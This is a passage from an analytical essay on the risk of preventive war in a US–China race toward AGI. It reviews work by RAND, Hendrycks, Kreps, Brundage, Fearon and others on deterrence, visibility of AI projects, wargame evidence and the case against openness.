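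Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* later suggested relying on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats to attack. This approach would provoke fewer false alarms, but it needs more trust, and Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a halt that nobody could enforce.

Formal models give some support to both sides. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, treats the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation brings the most growth but each country does best by sabotaging the other. Adding powerful new weapons or the option of a preemptive strike makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers that grow over time and threaten both countries. A large shared loss has a similar effect in the model by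 Abraham and colleagues.

### How likely is a preventive attack?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) are much less worried about war than Hendrycks and his co-authors. They set out variables that shape the pressure for preventive war, and use three scenarios to examine how that pressure might lead to an attack over AGI. They conclude that the probability of war is low, though they think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

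The strike threshold may partly explain the difference. A state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do and may expect it to reduce the state's losses in a war, including one that begins with a mistaken strike. A state without AGI has to risk war with a strong opponent on the basis of a forecast. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the most dangerous half-hidden programme may be that of a country trying to catch up while the leader watches.

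According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, because leaders can imagine almost any danger. But it might also discourage them from taking great risks when they do not know how large or near the danger is. Which effect is stronger probably depends largely on whether leaders expect to learn more before the project is finished or buried.

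An attack also requires leaders who believe the technology will work. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* predicts that China will follow American AI development closely, because American projects will probably not be secure enough to prevent it. But it adds that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence. Chinese leaders might therefore see an American project quite clearly and still not think it worth attacking.

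### Ambiguity, speed and belief

The collection by Kreps and colleagues includes conflicting views about where the main danger lies. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the main danger is the long period before AGI, when states know that something important is coming but cannot judge each other's capabilities or intentions. Faster AI development in reasonably plain view would shorten this period of guessing. She even expects AGI to calm crises by helping leaders predict how a rival will interpret their actions.

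Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, thinks that unrestrained speed is the danger. Companies and governments in a hurry neglect safety and security, and a military balance that changes within weeks leaves no time to build the habits and hotlines that helped keep the Cold War stable. A state might attack on incomplete information if it believed a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons. Brundage also fears a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other faster than people can intervene.

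They disagree partly about how much racing adds to the danger each year. A 2 per cent annual chance of war adds up to about 33 per cent over 20 years. If racing shortened the period to five years but raised the annual chance to 8 per cent, the total would be about 34 per cent. In this example, Kreps is right only if racing makes each year less than about four times as dangerous.

Her argument also depends on governments and companies publishing test results and letting others estimate their computing power. She admits that a state that does this while its rival stays secret may put itself at a disadvantage. Competitors in a close race have the strongest reasons for secrecy, so the fast and visible development she hopes for may be hard to achieve. She assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and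 more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Progress since then has been much closer to Brundage's forecast. The ambiguous period may therefore be short whatever governments do, so visibility during it is the more useful part of her advice.

Fearon, a political scientist who studies the causes of war, doubts that either period would give anyone a decisive military advantage over a nuclear power. To disarm such a country, an attacker would have to find and destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads at almost the same time, in an operation it could never properly rehearse. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a bomb smuggled in by sea. North Korea's economy is tiny beside America's, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. Fearon also thinks nuclear forces could protect their orders by combining strong encryption with random codes on paper. If used properly,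 these codes would not depend on the mathematics in which Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses.

If Fearon is right, a preventive strike on an AI project would bring less benefit than many people think and would still risk nuclear war. His argument is less reassuring for countries without nuclear weapons. He also accepts that AI could make a first strike against current forces more likely to succeed, and that the steps countries take to restore their security could create new dangers.

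Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe. If one government was convinced that another would soon be capable of a disarming AI-enabled strike, that belief could cause a war even if such a strike was technically impossible. He therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces. This may be hard, because AI companies attract investors by making large promises, and governments have little control over them.

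Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, describes a related problem for people who advise governments. Clark concludes from RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a later version of the work by Burdette and Demelash, that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Explaining the technology to leaders could therefore increase the danger, but keeping them ignorant also seems unwise. A leader who understood both AI and Fearon's argument might be less inclined to attack than one who had heard only about AI.

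### Evidence from games

Nobody has fought a war over AGI, so researchers also use role-playing games. In one, Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, draws on the experience of people who ran 43 games over four years. It reports that AI races were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. These are facilitators' observations from games designed to explore possible futures, and the players had the AI of several years ago in mind.

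RAND has run a more specialised series, the Day After AGI exercises. Participants play senior officials of the US National Security Council who meet to recommend a response to an acute crisis caused by a development in AI. The exercises could show which facts American officials ask for first and how quickly they consider force, but not how a foreign government would react to their decision, because every participant plays an American.

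Neither design isolates the effect of visibility. To do that, organisers would have to present many similar teams with the same rival project, show some teams everything and others only fragments, and compare how often each group raced, hardened or attacked. Even then, players would know no real city was at risk, which would probably make them bolder than officials.

### The case against openness

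Openness could be more dangerous than partial concealment because it would show a rival what to copy. Brundage reports that the leading AI companies are years away from being able to keep out a capable foreign intelligence service. A developer that explained its methods to calm a rival would be giving away what that service would otherwise have to steal, and the rival might then catch up. If accelerating changes the odds more in a close race than in a lopsided one, as assumed in the extended version of the race model, both countries would then have more reason to speed up. They might have moved more slowly if the rival could only guess at the developer's lead.

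Openness would also show a rival what to attack, as Schelling noticed about missile inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a conspicuous national project to build superintelligence would alert rivals and invite sabotage even without inspectors. A government cannot completely hide such a large project, but it can lower the chance that a strike would succeed by leaving an attacker unsure which of 20 buildings holds the important work.

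The most serious objection to openness is that it may prove to a rival that the rival is losing. In the three-way model of visibility, openness protected harmless programmes because the rival had nothing to fear from them. But a superintelligence project might alarm a rival even if its owner wanted only to cure diseases, because the finished system could also be used for conquest. A rival that had seen only scattered signs might wait, judging its chance of falling permanently behind to be just below the level at which it would strike. If the owner then opened its laboratories and showed that the chance was much higher, the rival would attack.

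Mueller mentions that Japan went to war in 1941 out of strategic desperation, and he can imagine Chinese leaders feeling similarly desperate about a decisive loss in the AI race. Inspectors could check what an AI project is doing now but not how it will be used later, as was the case at Osirak. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. The leading country could offer to share the benefits, but its rival would have to trust it to keep that promise after it no longer needed to.
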